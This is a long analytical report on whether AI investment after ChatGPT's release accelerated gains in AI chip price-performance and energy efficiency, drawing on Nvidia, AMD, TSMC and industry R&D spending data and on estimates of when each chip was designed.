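# Did the AI investment boom after 2022 speed up improvement in AI chips per dollar and per watt?

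## The question and the measures needed to answer it

An AI accelerator is a chip that companies build or sell mainly for AI work. The best known are Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs), and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Training and running an AI model both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and accelerators perform a great many of these at once. Much of the cost of AI therefore depends on how much arithmetic accelerators can do per dollar and per watt.

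That amount was rising long before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next four years, spending on accelerators, and on the firms that design and make them, grew many times over. "The boom" here means that rise in spending. Many of these firms also do the research that improves chips, so one might expect chips to have improved faster afterwards. The first question is whether they did, which is a matter of measurement. The second, which is harder, is whether the boom was the cause. The third is how much faster hardware improves when firms put more research into it, and whether four years of data are enough to tell.

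### Measuring what a chip does

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Current accelerators perform thousands of trillions per second. Their circuits typically multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single step, which counts as two operations.

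A chip's speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number and how it arranges them. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study of 102 Nvidia chips. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but AI models tolerate a good deal of imprecision. The research group Epoch AI writes in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further.

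Comparing chips across different number formats can greatly distort the measured rate of progress. Nvidia (2022) listed a 16-bit speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s for its 2020 A100 chip and a preliminary figure of about 1,000 trillion for its 2022 H100, a gain of 3.2 times. The H100 also had a new 8-bit format that ran at about 2,000 trillion, or 6.4 times the A100's 16-bit speed. Nvidia listed a further doubling for "sparse" calculations, in which at least two of every four numbers are zero and the hardware skips the zeros. Comparing the H100's sparse 8-bit speed with the A100's ordinary 16-bit speed therefore gives a gain of almost 13 times.

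Total Processing Performance, a measure used in US export rules, corrects for some of this by multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits. The H100 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits, so its score, in trillions, is 16,000 either way. The A100 scores about 5,000, which brings the ratio between the two chips back to 3.2. The correction works less well when a designer favors one format. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that 4-bit arithmetic runs about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip, so the chip scores higher at 4 bits than at 8.

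Price-performance is computing performance divided by the price of the hardware, usually in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. It can improve even as chips become more expensive. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, yet the later chip performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Price data are less reliable than performance data. Large buyers negotiate privately, and Google long offered its TPUs only for rent, so Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated prices from cloud rental rates by assuming a 40% profit margin. Some researchers, including Del Sozzo and colleagues, also do not adjust prices for inflation. This matters more when comparing the years before and after ChatGPT, because inflation was unusually high in 2021 and 2022.

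Performance per watt is computing performance divided by the power the chip or system draws. A watt is one joule per second, so the ratio is also the number of operations per joule of energy. Researchers normally use the thermal design power listed on the specification sheet, which is the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove. This figure only approximates power use, because designers calculate it in different ways and actual draw moves above and below it. The figure for a single chip also omits the networking, cooling and other equipment around it.

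All the speeds above are peak performance, the maximum on the specification sheet. Delivered performance is what a real workload achieves, and Epoch AI put it at roughly 20% to 70% of peak for AI training. Often the arithmetic circuits sit idle waiting for data from memory, which has improved more slowly than they have. If a new chip doubles peak speed but users can keep only 40% of it busy, compared with 50% of the old one, delivered speed rises by a factor of 1.6. Peak figures can also understate improvement, because better memory, networking and software raise delivered performance without changing the peak. Nvidia advertised "up to" 30 times the A100's performance for the H100 on some AI workloads, using whole clusters and the new 8-bit format. Long-run studies use peak figures because they exist for nearly every chip over many years.

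### Who makes an accelerator

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own chips but have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For nearly all leading accelerators, the foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, lets TSMC fit more transistors into a given area. TSMC also joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it gets from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, according to Epoch AI. TSMC and the memory makers depend on toolmakers, above all ASML of the Netherlands, the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on chips.

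Other firms then assemble the accelerators into servers and racks. Most buyers are cloud companies and AI developers, and some, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of the accelerators that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for more than 66% of the computing capacity.

The gains in a better accelerator may come from research at several companies. For example, TSMC and ASML develop the technology for a new process node, while Nvidia develops new number formats. Relating progress to research therefore requires deciding whose research to count, and Nvidia's budget alone is too narrow.

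### The boom and the main chips

Nvidia's data center revenue indicates the scale of the boom. Nvidia (2022) reported $3.83 billion for the quarter that ended on October 30, 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT's release. That was already 31% more than a year earlier. Nvidia (2023) reported $14.51 billion for the same quarter a year later. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, the company reported $107.6 billion, about 28 times the 2022 figure.

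The chips of the period came out on a different clock:

| Nvidia chip | Milestone | Distance from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | In production and shipping, May 2020 | 30 months before |
| H100 | Announced March 2022 | 8 months before |
| H100 | First systems due, October 2022 | 1 month before |
| Blackwell | Announced March 2024 | 16 months after |
| Blackwell Ultra | Products due in the second half of 2025 | 32 to 37 months after |
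| Rubin | Launched January 2026 | 38 months after |
| Rubin | Production shipments due from fall 2026 | about 46 months after |

The H100 became the emblem of the boom, and by March 2023 Nvidia (2023) was promoting it as the answer to "surging demand" for generative AI. But Nvidia had announced the chip a year earlier, and in September 2022 Smith (2022), writing for the hardware publication AnandTech, reported that it was already in full production. Money that arrived after ChatGPT therefore did not make the H100 better than the A100. Counting the H100 as "after" in a before-and-after comparison, because most buyers got theirs in 2023 or later, would credit the boom with work that engineers had already finished. Rubin is a far better candidate for a chip that the boom could have influenced. It has only just reached customers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera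 Rubin generates $20 billion*, put its sales at $20 billion in its first quarter.

### Improvement and acceleration

Acceleration means a rise in the yearly percentage rate of improvement. Chips were already improving before 2022, so their improvement since then is not by itself evidence of acceleration.

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage follows the curve *Y* = *αe*^(*βt*), where *t* is time in years, *α* the starting level and *β* the growth parameter. The yearly growth rate is *e*^*β* − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / *β*. At 30% a year, performance doubles in 2.6 years and reaches 2.9 times its starting level after four years. At 50% a year, it doubles in 1.7 years and reaches 5.1 times its starting level after four years. A shift from 30% to 50% would therefore matter a great deal to anyone paying for computation.

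Steady percentage growth can look like acceleration because each step is bigger than the last. A chip line that improves by a constant 30% goes from 100 to 130, 169 and then 220. On a logarithmic scale, the same numbers form a straight line, and acceleration would appear as an upward bend.

A single jump in performance can also be mistaken for a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. Suppose performance grows at 30% a year, and one new chip, released two years after its predecessor, also introduces a format that doubles its speed. The new chip is 3.4 times as fast, which works out at 84% a year. The gain is real and useful, but if no further format follows, growth returns to the underlying rate of 30% with the next chip.

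Total computing capacity is also a poor guide because it can grow without chips improving. A factory that made twice as many identical H100s would double the capacity it produced without changing computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates on its *AI chips* page that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and much of that growth comes from making more chips.

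### The boom as a natural experiment

Research spending and technical progress normally influence each other. Firms spend more when they expect improvements to come easily, and improvements bring in revenue that pays for more research. If the two rise together, it is hard to know which drove which. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, events that change one condition for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study, much as a scientist might in a laboratory. The boom is a tempting case. Money poured into AI chips because a chatbot became popular, and not because chip engineers had suddenly found their work easier. (The separation is imperfect, since better chips had helped to make ChatGPT possible.)

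The boom's effect is hard to isolate because the money came in over several years after ChatGPT's release, and other things changed at nearly the same time as the release. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia later sold a slower chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. An average over all new chips will understate engineering progress if it includes chips like the H20.

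It would also need a firm baseline, an estimate of how fast chips were improving beforehand. Epoch AI's 2023 study gives an imprecise one. It found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% range from 1.6 to 2.9 years. That range is equivalent to improvement of about 27% to 54% a year, which includes both the "slow" and the "fast" path in the example above.

Estimating the boom's effect also requires a comparison group of similar chips that did not receive the extra investment. Suppose the annual improvement rate rose from 30% to 45% for accelerators, while it rose from 20% to 30% for phone processors. Something common to all chips would probably explain ten points of the accelerators' rise, leaving five for the boom. In practice, the boom affects every comparison group. TSMC also makes phone processors, so they benefit from any process research that AI revenue pays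 for, and a comparison with them would then understate the boom's effect. Higher prices bias the comparison in the other direction. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips in 2025 raised prices for the makers of phones, cars and game consoles, who buy memory from the same suppliers. This makes the comparison group look worse, which would overstate the boom's effect.

The short time since 2022 is the main limitation. Chips take years to develop, and new generations arrive so seldom that four years provide only a handful of observations. With so few, small choices in measurement can change the result substantially. For example, the 3.2-fold gain from the A100 to the H100 works out to about 87% a year if measured to the H100's announcement, but about 62% if measured to the date the first systems were due to ship.

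### Two effects of demand

Demand can both raise and lower chip performance per dollar, which would complicate the answer even with perfect data. Higher revenue can pay for research that leads to better chips, but this takes years. Higher demand can also raise the price of existing chips within weeks.

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and sells for $25,000 provides 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If buyers bid the price up to $35,000 during a shortage, the same chip provides 29 billion, a 29% fall in price-performance. When the shortage ends and the price returns to $25,000, the recovery will look like technical progress even though the chip is still the same. Flat price-performance in the first years of a boom is therefore compatible with engineering that is improving faster than before.

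The price of an AI chip can rise because Nvidia charges more over its costs or because suppliers charge Nvidia more. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the sale price left after the cost of production, was 53.6% in the last quarter before ChatGPT, as DIGITIMES reported, and 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. The first figure was unusually low; a year earlier, the margin had been about 65%. On the supplier side, memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on accelerator production in late 2025. Shilov reported that by November 2026, rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the following fiscal year.

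Performance per watt doesn't depend on price, so it is the better guide to engineering progress while chips are scarce. But designers can usually make a chip faster by letting it draw disproportionately more power, which lowers its performance per watt. They have good reason to do this when customers want speed above almost everything else, and to do the opposite when customers are short of electricity. A change in performance per watt may therefore reflect what customers wanted as well as engineering progress.

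## How much research and capital spending grew

The boom could speed up chip research only if some of the money reached research teams. Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue rose about 28-fold in the four years after ChatGPT's release, but its research spending rose far less. Nvidia spent 14.2% of its revenue on research in the year to January 2024, according to *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*, and 8.6% two years later. The share fell to 7.5% in the first half of the following year. Research spending still grew a great deal because total revenue rose so fast, but revenue growth overstates the increase in research spending many times over.

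### Spending by company

The table below gives research spending in billions of dollars. The Nvidia figures come from the same statements and are for fiscal years that end in late January, so the year to January 2026 appears as 2025. The AMD figures come from PortfolioSavvy's *Research and Development Expense of ADVANCED MICRO DEVICES INC*, a compilation of the company's filings. Broadcom, which helps cloud companies design their own accelerators, reports its chip and software research separately in *Segment Information*. The figures for Intel and Samsung's chip business come from a ranking by the market research firm TechInsights, as reported by TechSpot. TSMC's 2024 figure and the growth rate used to calculate its 2023 figure come from the same ranking. TSMC reports in Taiwanese dollars, and its 2025 figure is converted at the exchange rate implied by its 2024 figure. The last two columns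 assume inflation of 3% a year, close to the rise in US consumer prices.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest year in 2023 dollars | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.7 | 12.9 | 18.5 | 17.4 | +101% |
| AMD | 5.9 | 6.5 | 7.5 (year to September) | 7.1 | +21% |
| Broadcom, chips only | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | +11% |
| TSMC | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.2 | +24% |
| Samsung, chips only | 5.5 | 9.5 | — | 9.2 | +66% |
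| Intel | 16.0 | 16.5 | — | 16.1 | 0% |

Nvidia doubled its research spending in two years, growing it much faster than any other company in the table over the same period. By 2025 it was spending more on research than Intel, the industry's largest research spender, had in 2024.

Growth picked up again in 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported research spending of $13.4 billion for the six months to July, 62% more than a year earlier. AMD reported $2.40 billion for the first quarter, up 39%, and Broadcom reported $2.97 billion for its own first quarter, up 32%, though that total includes software. These are the fastest increases of the boom for AMD and Nvidia, and they came more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

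### The industry total and its earlier trend

Figures for individual companies can mislead because companies buy one another and hire one another's engineers. Industry totals mostly avoid this problem. The longest-running survey is the *McClean Report*, which IC Insights published until TechInsights took it over.

Worldwide research spending by chip companies grew 3.6% a year from 2013 to 2018, reaching $64.6 billion, according to Electronic Design's coverage of the 2019 edition of IC Insights' report. The average over the previous forty years was 14.5% a year. Mergers explain a good part of the slowdown, because the merged companies cut overlapping research. Spending rose only 1% in both 2015 and 2016, then 6% in 2017 and 7% in 2018. The 3.6% average is therefore a low baseline, and growth had already risen above it well before ChatGPT. IC Insights expected growth of 5.5% a year from 2018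 to 2023.

A later forecast is more useful because it comes from just before the boom. According to Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record*, IC Insights put R&D spending at $68.4 billion in 2020. It expected spending to reach $71.4 billion in 2021 and then grow 5.8% a year to $89.3 billion in 2025.

For 2024, TechInsights found that the twenty largest spenders put $98.7 billion into research, up 17%. Particle.news' *Samsung's 71% R&D Surge Reshapes Chip Spending Rankings* adds that these twenty accounted for about 96% of the industry, which implies a total of about $103 billion. How far that lies above the earlier trend depends on which trend one uses:

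| Earlier trend | Spending it implies for 2024 | Actual spending above it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% a year from 2018 | $79.9 billion | 29% |
| 5.5% a year from 2018 | $89.1 billion | 15% |
| The 2021 forecast | $84.6 billion | 22% |

All three comparisons are in nominal dollars, and inflation accounts for much of the gap. US consumer prices rose about 21% from 2020 to 2024. If IC Insights assumed inflation of 2% a year, it would have expected a rise of about 8%. Removing the inflation above that level would cut the 22% in the last row to roughly 9%.

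The timing of that remaining 9% fits the boom fairly well. If the top twenty also accounted for 96% of spending in 2023, the industry spent about $88 billion that year. This was 10% above the 2021 forecast, but unexpected inflation explains the entire excess. On these figures, research spending exceeded the forecast in real terms only in 2024.

However, the survey's editions are hard to reconcile. TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending*, which covers 2023, puts Intel's R&D spending at $16.0 billion, or 16% of the industry total. That implies a total of about $100 billion, so industry spending would have grown by only about 3% in 2024, while spending by the twenty largest companies grew by 17%. Spending by all the smaller companies would then have had to fall from about $16 billion to $4 billion in a single year. It is much more likely that TechInsights changed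 which companies or activities it counted, so growth rates within one edition are more reliable than comparisons between editions.

### Design, memory, manufacturing and tools

The top twenty spent about $14.3 billion more in 2024 than in 2023. Nvidia and Samsung each added about $4 billion, together more than half of the increase. Intel and TSMC each added about $0.5 billion.

Among the designers, AMD shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. Its research spending grew 26% a year from 2018 to 2021, then jumped 76% in 2022, largely because AMD bought another chip designer, Xilinx, that February and took over its engineers. Although AMD competes directly with Nvidia for AI customers, growth slowed to under 14% a year from 2022 to 2024, the first two years of the boom, and recovered only in 2025.

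Nvidia's research spending was growing quickly before the boom too. In the *Business* section of its latest annual report, Nvidia says it has spent more than $76.7 billion on research since its founding in 1993. It spent $40.1 billion of that in the last three fiscal years, leaving $36.6 billion for the previous three decades. These totals give a rough estimate of the earlier trend. If spending grows at a constant rate *g* for a long time, each year's spending is about *g* times everything spent before it. Nvidia spent $8.7 billion in the year to January 2024, and 8.7 / 36.6 gives a *g* of about 24% a year. Growth averaged 46% over the next two years, so it did speed up, but from a rate that would already be very high in most industries. The 24% is a long-run average, and Nvidia's research spending probably grew faster than that in the years just before ChatGPT, partly because the company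 bought the networking firm Mellanox in 2020.

Samsung's increase is harder to interpret. TechPowerUp reported that IC Insights put Samsung's chip research at $5.6 billion in 2020, so the $5.5 billion for 2023 suggests that spending was flat for three years before it rose 71%. A change in what the survey counts could explain some of the jump. Samsung makes both memory and processors, and TechSpot linked the higher spending partly to a new generation of processor manufacturing, so only part of the increase can have gone into the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use.

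Memory makers' research spending does not closely follow their sales, at least within the same year. In 2017, when memory prices were high, SK Hynix's sales rose 79% while its research spending rose 14%, according to Design & Reuse's *Top 10 Semiconductor R&D Spenders Increase Outlays 6% in 2017*.

In manufacturing, TSMC raised its research spending by 8.8% in 2024 and 21% in 2025. The 2025 increase was similar to those in 2017 (20%) and 2020 (24%). Hutcheson (2025), in *The R&D Crisis redux*, estimates that the research cost of each new process node has been close to 30% higher than that of the one before, and that a coming 0.7-nanometer-class process will cost between $8 billion and $10 billion. If a new node arrives every two to three years, research spending has to grow by 9% to 14% a year to maintain that pace. TSMC's grew about 15% a year from 2023 to 2025, so most of the increase may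 have gone toward keeping new nodes arriving at the same rate.

These rankings cover companies that sell chips, so they leave out toolmakers such as ASML and Applied Materials. SEMI (2026), the chip equipment industry's trade association, reported that worldwide equipment sales rose from $117.1 billion in 2024 to $135.1 billion in 2025. If toolmakers spent 15% of their sales on research, a round number used for illustration, the extra $18 billion in sales would add about $2.7 billion to their research spending. That is about half of Nvidia's own increase in research spending in the same year.

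### Capital spending

Most spending on chip factories buys production capacity, which does not by itself make chips better, so a measure of research input should exclude capital spending.

SEMI expects sales of wafer-fabrication equipment, the largest part of the equipment market, to grow 23% in 2026 to $143.9 billion. It attributes the increase to advanced memory, especially HBM, and to leading-edge processors. The chip designers buy little of this equipment because they own no factories. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports capital spending of $6.1 billion for the year to January 2026, a third of what the company spent on research. Broadcom (2025) reported capital spending of $237 million for the last quarter of its fiscal 2025, about 1% of revenue.

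Capital spending can still lower the cost of computation without any new research. One way is through learning. Manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it, mainly by reducing the share of defective chips. A common model of this is *c* = *c*₁*Q*^(−*b*), where *c* is the cost of a unit, *Q* the cumulative number produced, *c*₁ the cost of the first unit and *b* the strength of learning. With *b* = 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output reduces unit cost by 20%. If a boom causes three doublings in a period that would otherwise have had one, unit cost falls by 49% instead of 20%. This example overstates the effect of learning, because manufacturers lose part of the cost reduction when they move to a new chip or process node.

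The other way is through scale. If a process node costs $10 billion to develop, that adds $10,000 to the cost of each wafer (the silicon disk on which chips are made) when the manufacturer makes one million wafers, but only $1,000 when it makes ten million. Both effects improve price-performance if the savings reach buyers. Neither necessarily improves performance per watt, which is another reason to track the two measures separately.

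Capital and research spending partly overlap. When a manufacturer buys a new lithography machine, part of the price pays for the toolmaker's research. When a chip designer buys computers for its engineers, the purchase counts as capital spending, and the computers' depreciation later counts as a research expense. Adding the two totals would count those computers twice.

### How much of the rise was new research

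A company can spend more on chip research without doing more of it, most simply because pay rises. Nvidia reported that compensation for its research staff rose 29% in the year to January 2026, and attributed this to both more employees and higher pay. If the number of employees rose by 20%, for example, pay per employee rose by 7.5%, and only the 20% was additional research effort. Skilled chip engineers take years to train, so a sudden rise in demand for them tends to raise pay before it raises their number. When pay rises faster than consumer prices, adjusting research spending for consumer prices, as the table above does, overstates the growth in research effort.

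Nvidia's other large research cost is computing. The company reported that compute and infrastructure costs within research rose 79%, much faster than pay. If pay and computing made up the whole research budget, the reported growth rates would imply that computing rose from about $3.7 billion to $6.6 billion and accounted for just over half of the year's increase. This split is rough because the budget certainly includes other items. *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* reports $27.0 billion in multi-year commitments to rent cloud computing, which Nvidia says will support its research.

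Some of that computing helps engineers simulate and test new chips. But Nvidia also uses computing to train its own AI models, including Nemotron for agents and Cosmos for robots. Training these models may help sell chips and teach the designers something about what customers need, but it is different from designing a more efficient chip.

Software raises the same problem on a larger scale. Nvidia has about 31,000 employees in research and development, and more than half of its engineers work on software. The software engineers' work belongs in a study of delivered performance but not in one of peak specifications.

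Broadcom's research spending, excluding pay in shares, rose from $3.7 billion in fiscal 2023 to $6.0 billion in fiscal 2025. Most of the increase, $1.7 billion, was in software, after Broadcom bought the software company VMware in November 2023. Chips accounted for $0.5 billion. Using Broadcom's total to measure chip research would therefore overstate its growth as 59% instead of 18%.

Staff who move between products create an error in the other direction. Nvidia sells chips for games and cars as well as data centers, and a gaming engineer who switches to accelerators adds to AI chip research without adding to the company's total research spending. The published accounts do not split research spending by product, so the size of this error is unknown. I would guess it is smaller at Nvidia than elsewhere, because Nvidia's products share one basic design and much of the work already served all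 of them.

Intel's size is a further complication. Its research spending rose 3.1% in 2024, about the rate of inflation, and TechSpot reported that its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had begun cutting costs in its factory business. A 10% cut to Intel's research spending would remove about $1.7 billion, roughly 40% of what Nvidia added to its own in 2024. Such a cut would reduce the industry total more than it reduced AI-relevant research, since few leading accelerators come from Intel's factories. If the engineers Intel let go then went to Nvidia or TSMC, AI-relevant research would rise even as the industry total fell.

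TSMC's research is also difficult to assign to AI, because the company is developing its next main process for phones, AI and other high-performance computing together. It therefore makes more sense to count its process research in full, both before and after the boom, than to count about a fifth of its research based on AI accelerators' share of revenue. That share was a high-teens percentage in 2025, according to VectorShift.

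### A low and a high estimate

The estimates below combine these considerations into a rough range for research spending relevant to AI accelerators. They cover Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and Broadcom's chip business, and start from 2023 because it was the first full year of the boom and research budgets adjust slowly.

The high estimate counts all of Nvidia's research, including software and rented computing. Its trend is the 5.8% a year that IC Insights forecast in 2021, minus 2% for inflation. The low estimate counts half of Nvidia's research, as a crude way to exclude software. Its trend is 20% a year, minus 2% for inflation. The 20% is roughly in line with these companies' own growth rates before the boom, which were about 24% at Nvidia over the long run, 26% at AMD from 2018 to 2021, and 18% at TSMC from 2019 to 2023.

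| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Research in 2023 | $19.0 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Research in 2025 | $27.8 billion | $37.1 billion |
| Rise after inflation | 38% | 50% |
| Assumed earlier trend, after inflation | 18% a year | 3.8% a year |
| Above trend in 2025 | about 0% | 39% |
| Above trend in 2026, projected | 6% | 73% |

The 2026 row is a projection. It doubles Nvidia's first-half figure, multiplies AMD's first-quarter figure by four, and assumes that TSMC and Broadcom's chip business will each grow at the same rate as in 2025.

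The range is wide mainly because the estimates assume different trends. Switching the high estimate to the faster trend, with everything else unchanged, reduces its 2025 figure from 39% to 8%. Keeping the slower trend but counting only half of Nvidia's research reduces the 39% to 28%. Adding Samsung's chip research at its 2024 level would raise the high estimate only to 41%.

The true figure for 2025 probably lies between the two estimates, and we see no strong reason to prefer a particular point between them. The AI chip companies were already increasing their research spending far faster than the rest of the industry, and they might have kept that up for a few more years without ChatGPT. But no company can raise its research spending by 20% a year indefinitely, and without the boom's revenue these companies would have had trouble paying for such increases.

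Either way, the increase in research was modest until quite recently. Even the high estimate for 2025 is an increase of only about 40%, while Nvidia's revenue had multiplied many times over. The larger increases came in 2026, and chips take years to develop, so little of that research can have reached customers yet. This delay also makes the estimates less useful for a growth model.

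## When the chips were designed

Investment after 2022 could improve a chip only if its designers still had choices to make. Chip companies rarely say when they began work on a product, but the dates when they published roadmaps, showed samples and reported first shipments can be used to estimate roughly when it was designed.

### From research to shipment

A new accelerator goes through five overlapping stages. In process research, a foundry such as TSMC develops a new process node. In the architecture stage, the chip's designers choose its number formats, its memory and its links to other chips. In the design stage, engineers turn those choices into a layout of billions of transistors and simulate it. The foundry then makes the first samples, called first silicon, and engineers test them for faults. If they find a serious fault, they have to revise the layout and wait for new samples. In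 the last stage, the foundry produces the chip in volume.

Process research takes the longest. TSMC announced the site of its first 3-nanometer factory in 2017 and began volume production in December 2022, so that node took at least five years. New packaging is also slow to develop, such as TSMC's method for mounting chips on large rectangular panels. 龙 (2026), in *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议*, reported a plan for a trial line in 2026 at the earliest and volume production between late 2028 and mid-2029. That is two to three years from trial line to volume production, not counting the earlier research.

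The best dates for architecture and design come from Rubin. King and Savov (2024) reported in June 2024 that Nvidia was developing Rubin for 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reported that all six chips of the Rubin platform were back from the manufacturers by early January 2026. Design and first silicon therefore took at least 19 months, and volume shipments followed about eight months later. The 27-month total excludes any work Nvidia did before June 2024. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, says only that the chip took "several years to make".

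Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates that, in the last stage, bringing a new technology into existing chip factories takes months, printing a stock of new chips takes "many months", and building a new factory takes years.

The dates below assume that a chip first ships three to four years after work on its architecture begins. This is an estimate, since no company publishes its full development timeline. A much shorter period seems unlikely, because Nvidia's roadmap already listed a successor to Blackwell in October 2023, about three years before that successor, Rubin, shipped.

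### Which products the boom could have influenced

| Product | First shipments | Estimated start of architecture work | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | October 2022 | Late 2018 to late 2019 | Settled before the boom |
| Blackwell | Late 2024 | Late 2020 to late 2021 | Partly open |
| Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | Uses Blackwell's architecture | Partly open |
| Google's TPU v7 | Late 2025 | Late 2021 to late 2022 | Partly open |
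| Amazon's Trainium3 | December 2025 | Late 2021 to late 2022 | Partly open |
| Rubin | Fall 2026 | Fall 2022 to fall 2023 | Partly open |
| Rubin Ultra | Due 2027 | Uses Rubin's architecture | Partly open |
| Feynman, Nvidia's next architecture | Due 2028 | 2024 to 2025 | Begun after the boom started |

The H100 is the clearest case of a chip planned before the boom. Nvidia listed it on its April 2021 roadmap as "Ampere Next", 19 months before ChatGPT's release, according to The Next Platform, a data-center hardware publication.

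Blackwell's architecture was almost certainly fixed by the time the investment arrived, but its release date may still have been open. In *Nvidia's Plans To Crush Competition*, a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Xie (2023) believed that Nvidia had brought Blackwell forward because of competition from AMD, Intel and the cloud companies. The Next Platform instead suspected that Blackwell was running late and that the new roadmap helped to hide the delay. Based on Nvidia's old two-year release cycle, The Next Platform had expected the chip between March and May 2024. Nvidia announced it that March, so at least the announcement kept to the old schedule.

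Rubin is harder to place because its estimated start could be before or after ChatGPT's release. Most of the detailed design must have come afterwards, when Nvidia knew what its customers wanted and had far more money. But Mujtaba reports that TSMC makes Rubin on N3P, a version of its 3-nanometer process. The original 3-nanometer process entered volume production only a month after ChatGPT's release, so the boom may have shaped Rubin's circuits but had little to do with the basic manufacturing technology that let them fit on the chip.

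The design dates of Google's and Amazon's chips are less certain. Both companies had been designing accelerators for years, and a team revising an existing design may need less than three years. Like Rubin, their newest chips depend on older process research. In *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), TrendForce expected TSMC to make TPU v7, TPU v8 and Trainium3 on its 3-nanometer node.

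TSMC also scheduled its 2-nanometer node before the boom. In June 2022 it was planning to start production in 2025, and it did so late that year. The boom may have affected how much 2-nanometer capacity TSMC built, but it did not make production start earlier.

The design of HBM4, the memory that Rubin uses, was still partly undecided when the boom began. JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025, 39 months after HBM3, compared with six years between HBM2 and HBM3. This is one of the few dates that fit the idea that the boom sped up development. However, memory makers sold improved versions between standards, so progress was steadier than the gaps suggest.

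### What money could change quickly

The boom affected chip supply first. According to Patel and Xie, by October 2023 Nvidia had $11.15 billion in purchase commitments and similar obligations, plus $3.81 billion in prepaid supply agreements. It had also bought most of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. These deals let Nvidia ship more chips.

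More money can also move accelerators onto an existing node sooner. The H100 and Blackwell both use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometer technology. Rubin uses 3-nanometer technology, but it reached customers almost four years after TSMC began making 3-nanometer chips in volume, and long after phones had started using them. TrendForce expected AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity to rise from 5% in 2025 to 36% in 2026. If designers cut the delay from four years to two, accelerators would gain roughly one node. Improvement would appear to speed up only while the delay was shrinking.

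Racks and other equipment around the chip can change faster than the chip itself. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. (Vera and Grace are the general-purpose processors that Nvidia pairs with its Rubin and Blackwell GPUs.) Faster deployment lets buyers use the chips sooner but doesn't change the chips' specifications.

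New number formats take longer to add because they need new circuits. Nvidia introduced its 8-bit format with the H100 and its 4-bit format with Blackwell. A mid-generation chip can still make one format faster relative to the others, as Blackwell Ultra did with 4-bit arithmetic. Designers can do this without a new process node, so it is a plausible early effect of the boom on peak performance.

A richer company can also run more projects at once. Alongside the main Rubin chip, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, which SemiAnalysis describes as having 60% of the main chip's 4-bit speed and a less expensive type of memory. Around Christmas 2025, Nvidia also licensed the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models with very little delay, and took on its team. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said that the companies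 had begun working together perhaps six months before the deal and that the product would ship later in 2026. Development would therefore take about a year and a half at most, less than half the time assumed above for a new architecture, because Groq had already finished much of the research.

No comparable purchase can produce a new process node. Process engineers learn by running wafers through a factory, which takes months, and they use the results of each run to decide what to try next. A second team can test more ideas at once, but each run still takes months.

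### Did yearly releases bring faster progress?

Nvidia published its first yearly schedule in October 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. CRN's *Nvidia AI Chip Releases Move To ‘One-Year Rhythm’ With H100 Successors* reported that the company planned the H200 and the first Blackwell chip for 2024 and a successor, provisionally named X100, for 2025. By June 2024 the plan had changed to Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. Caulfield's *‘Accelerate Everything,’ NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*, on Nvidia's blog, reported Huang saying then that Nvidia would build and sell equipment for whole data centers on a "one-year rhythm".

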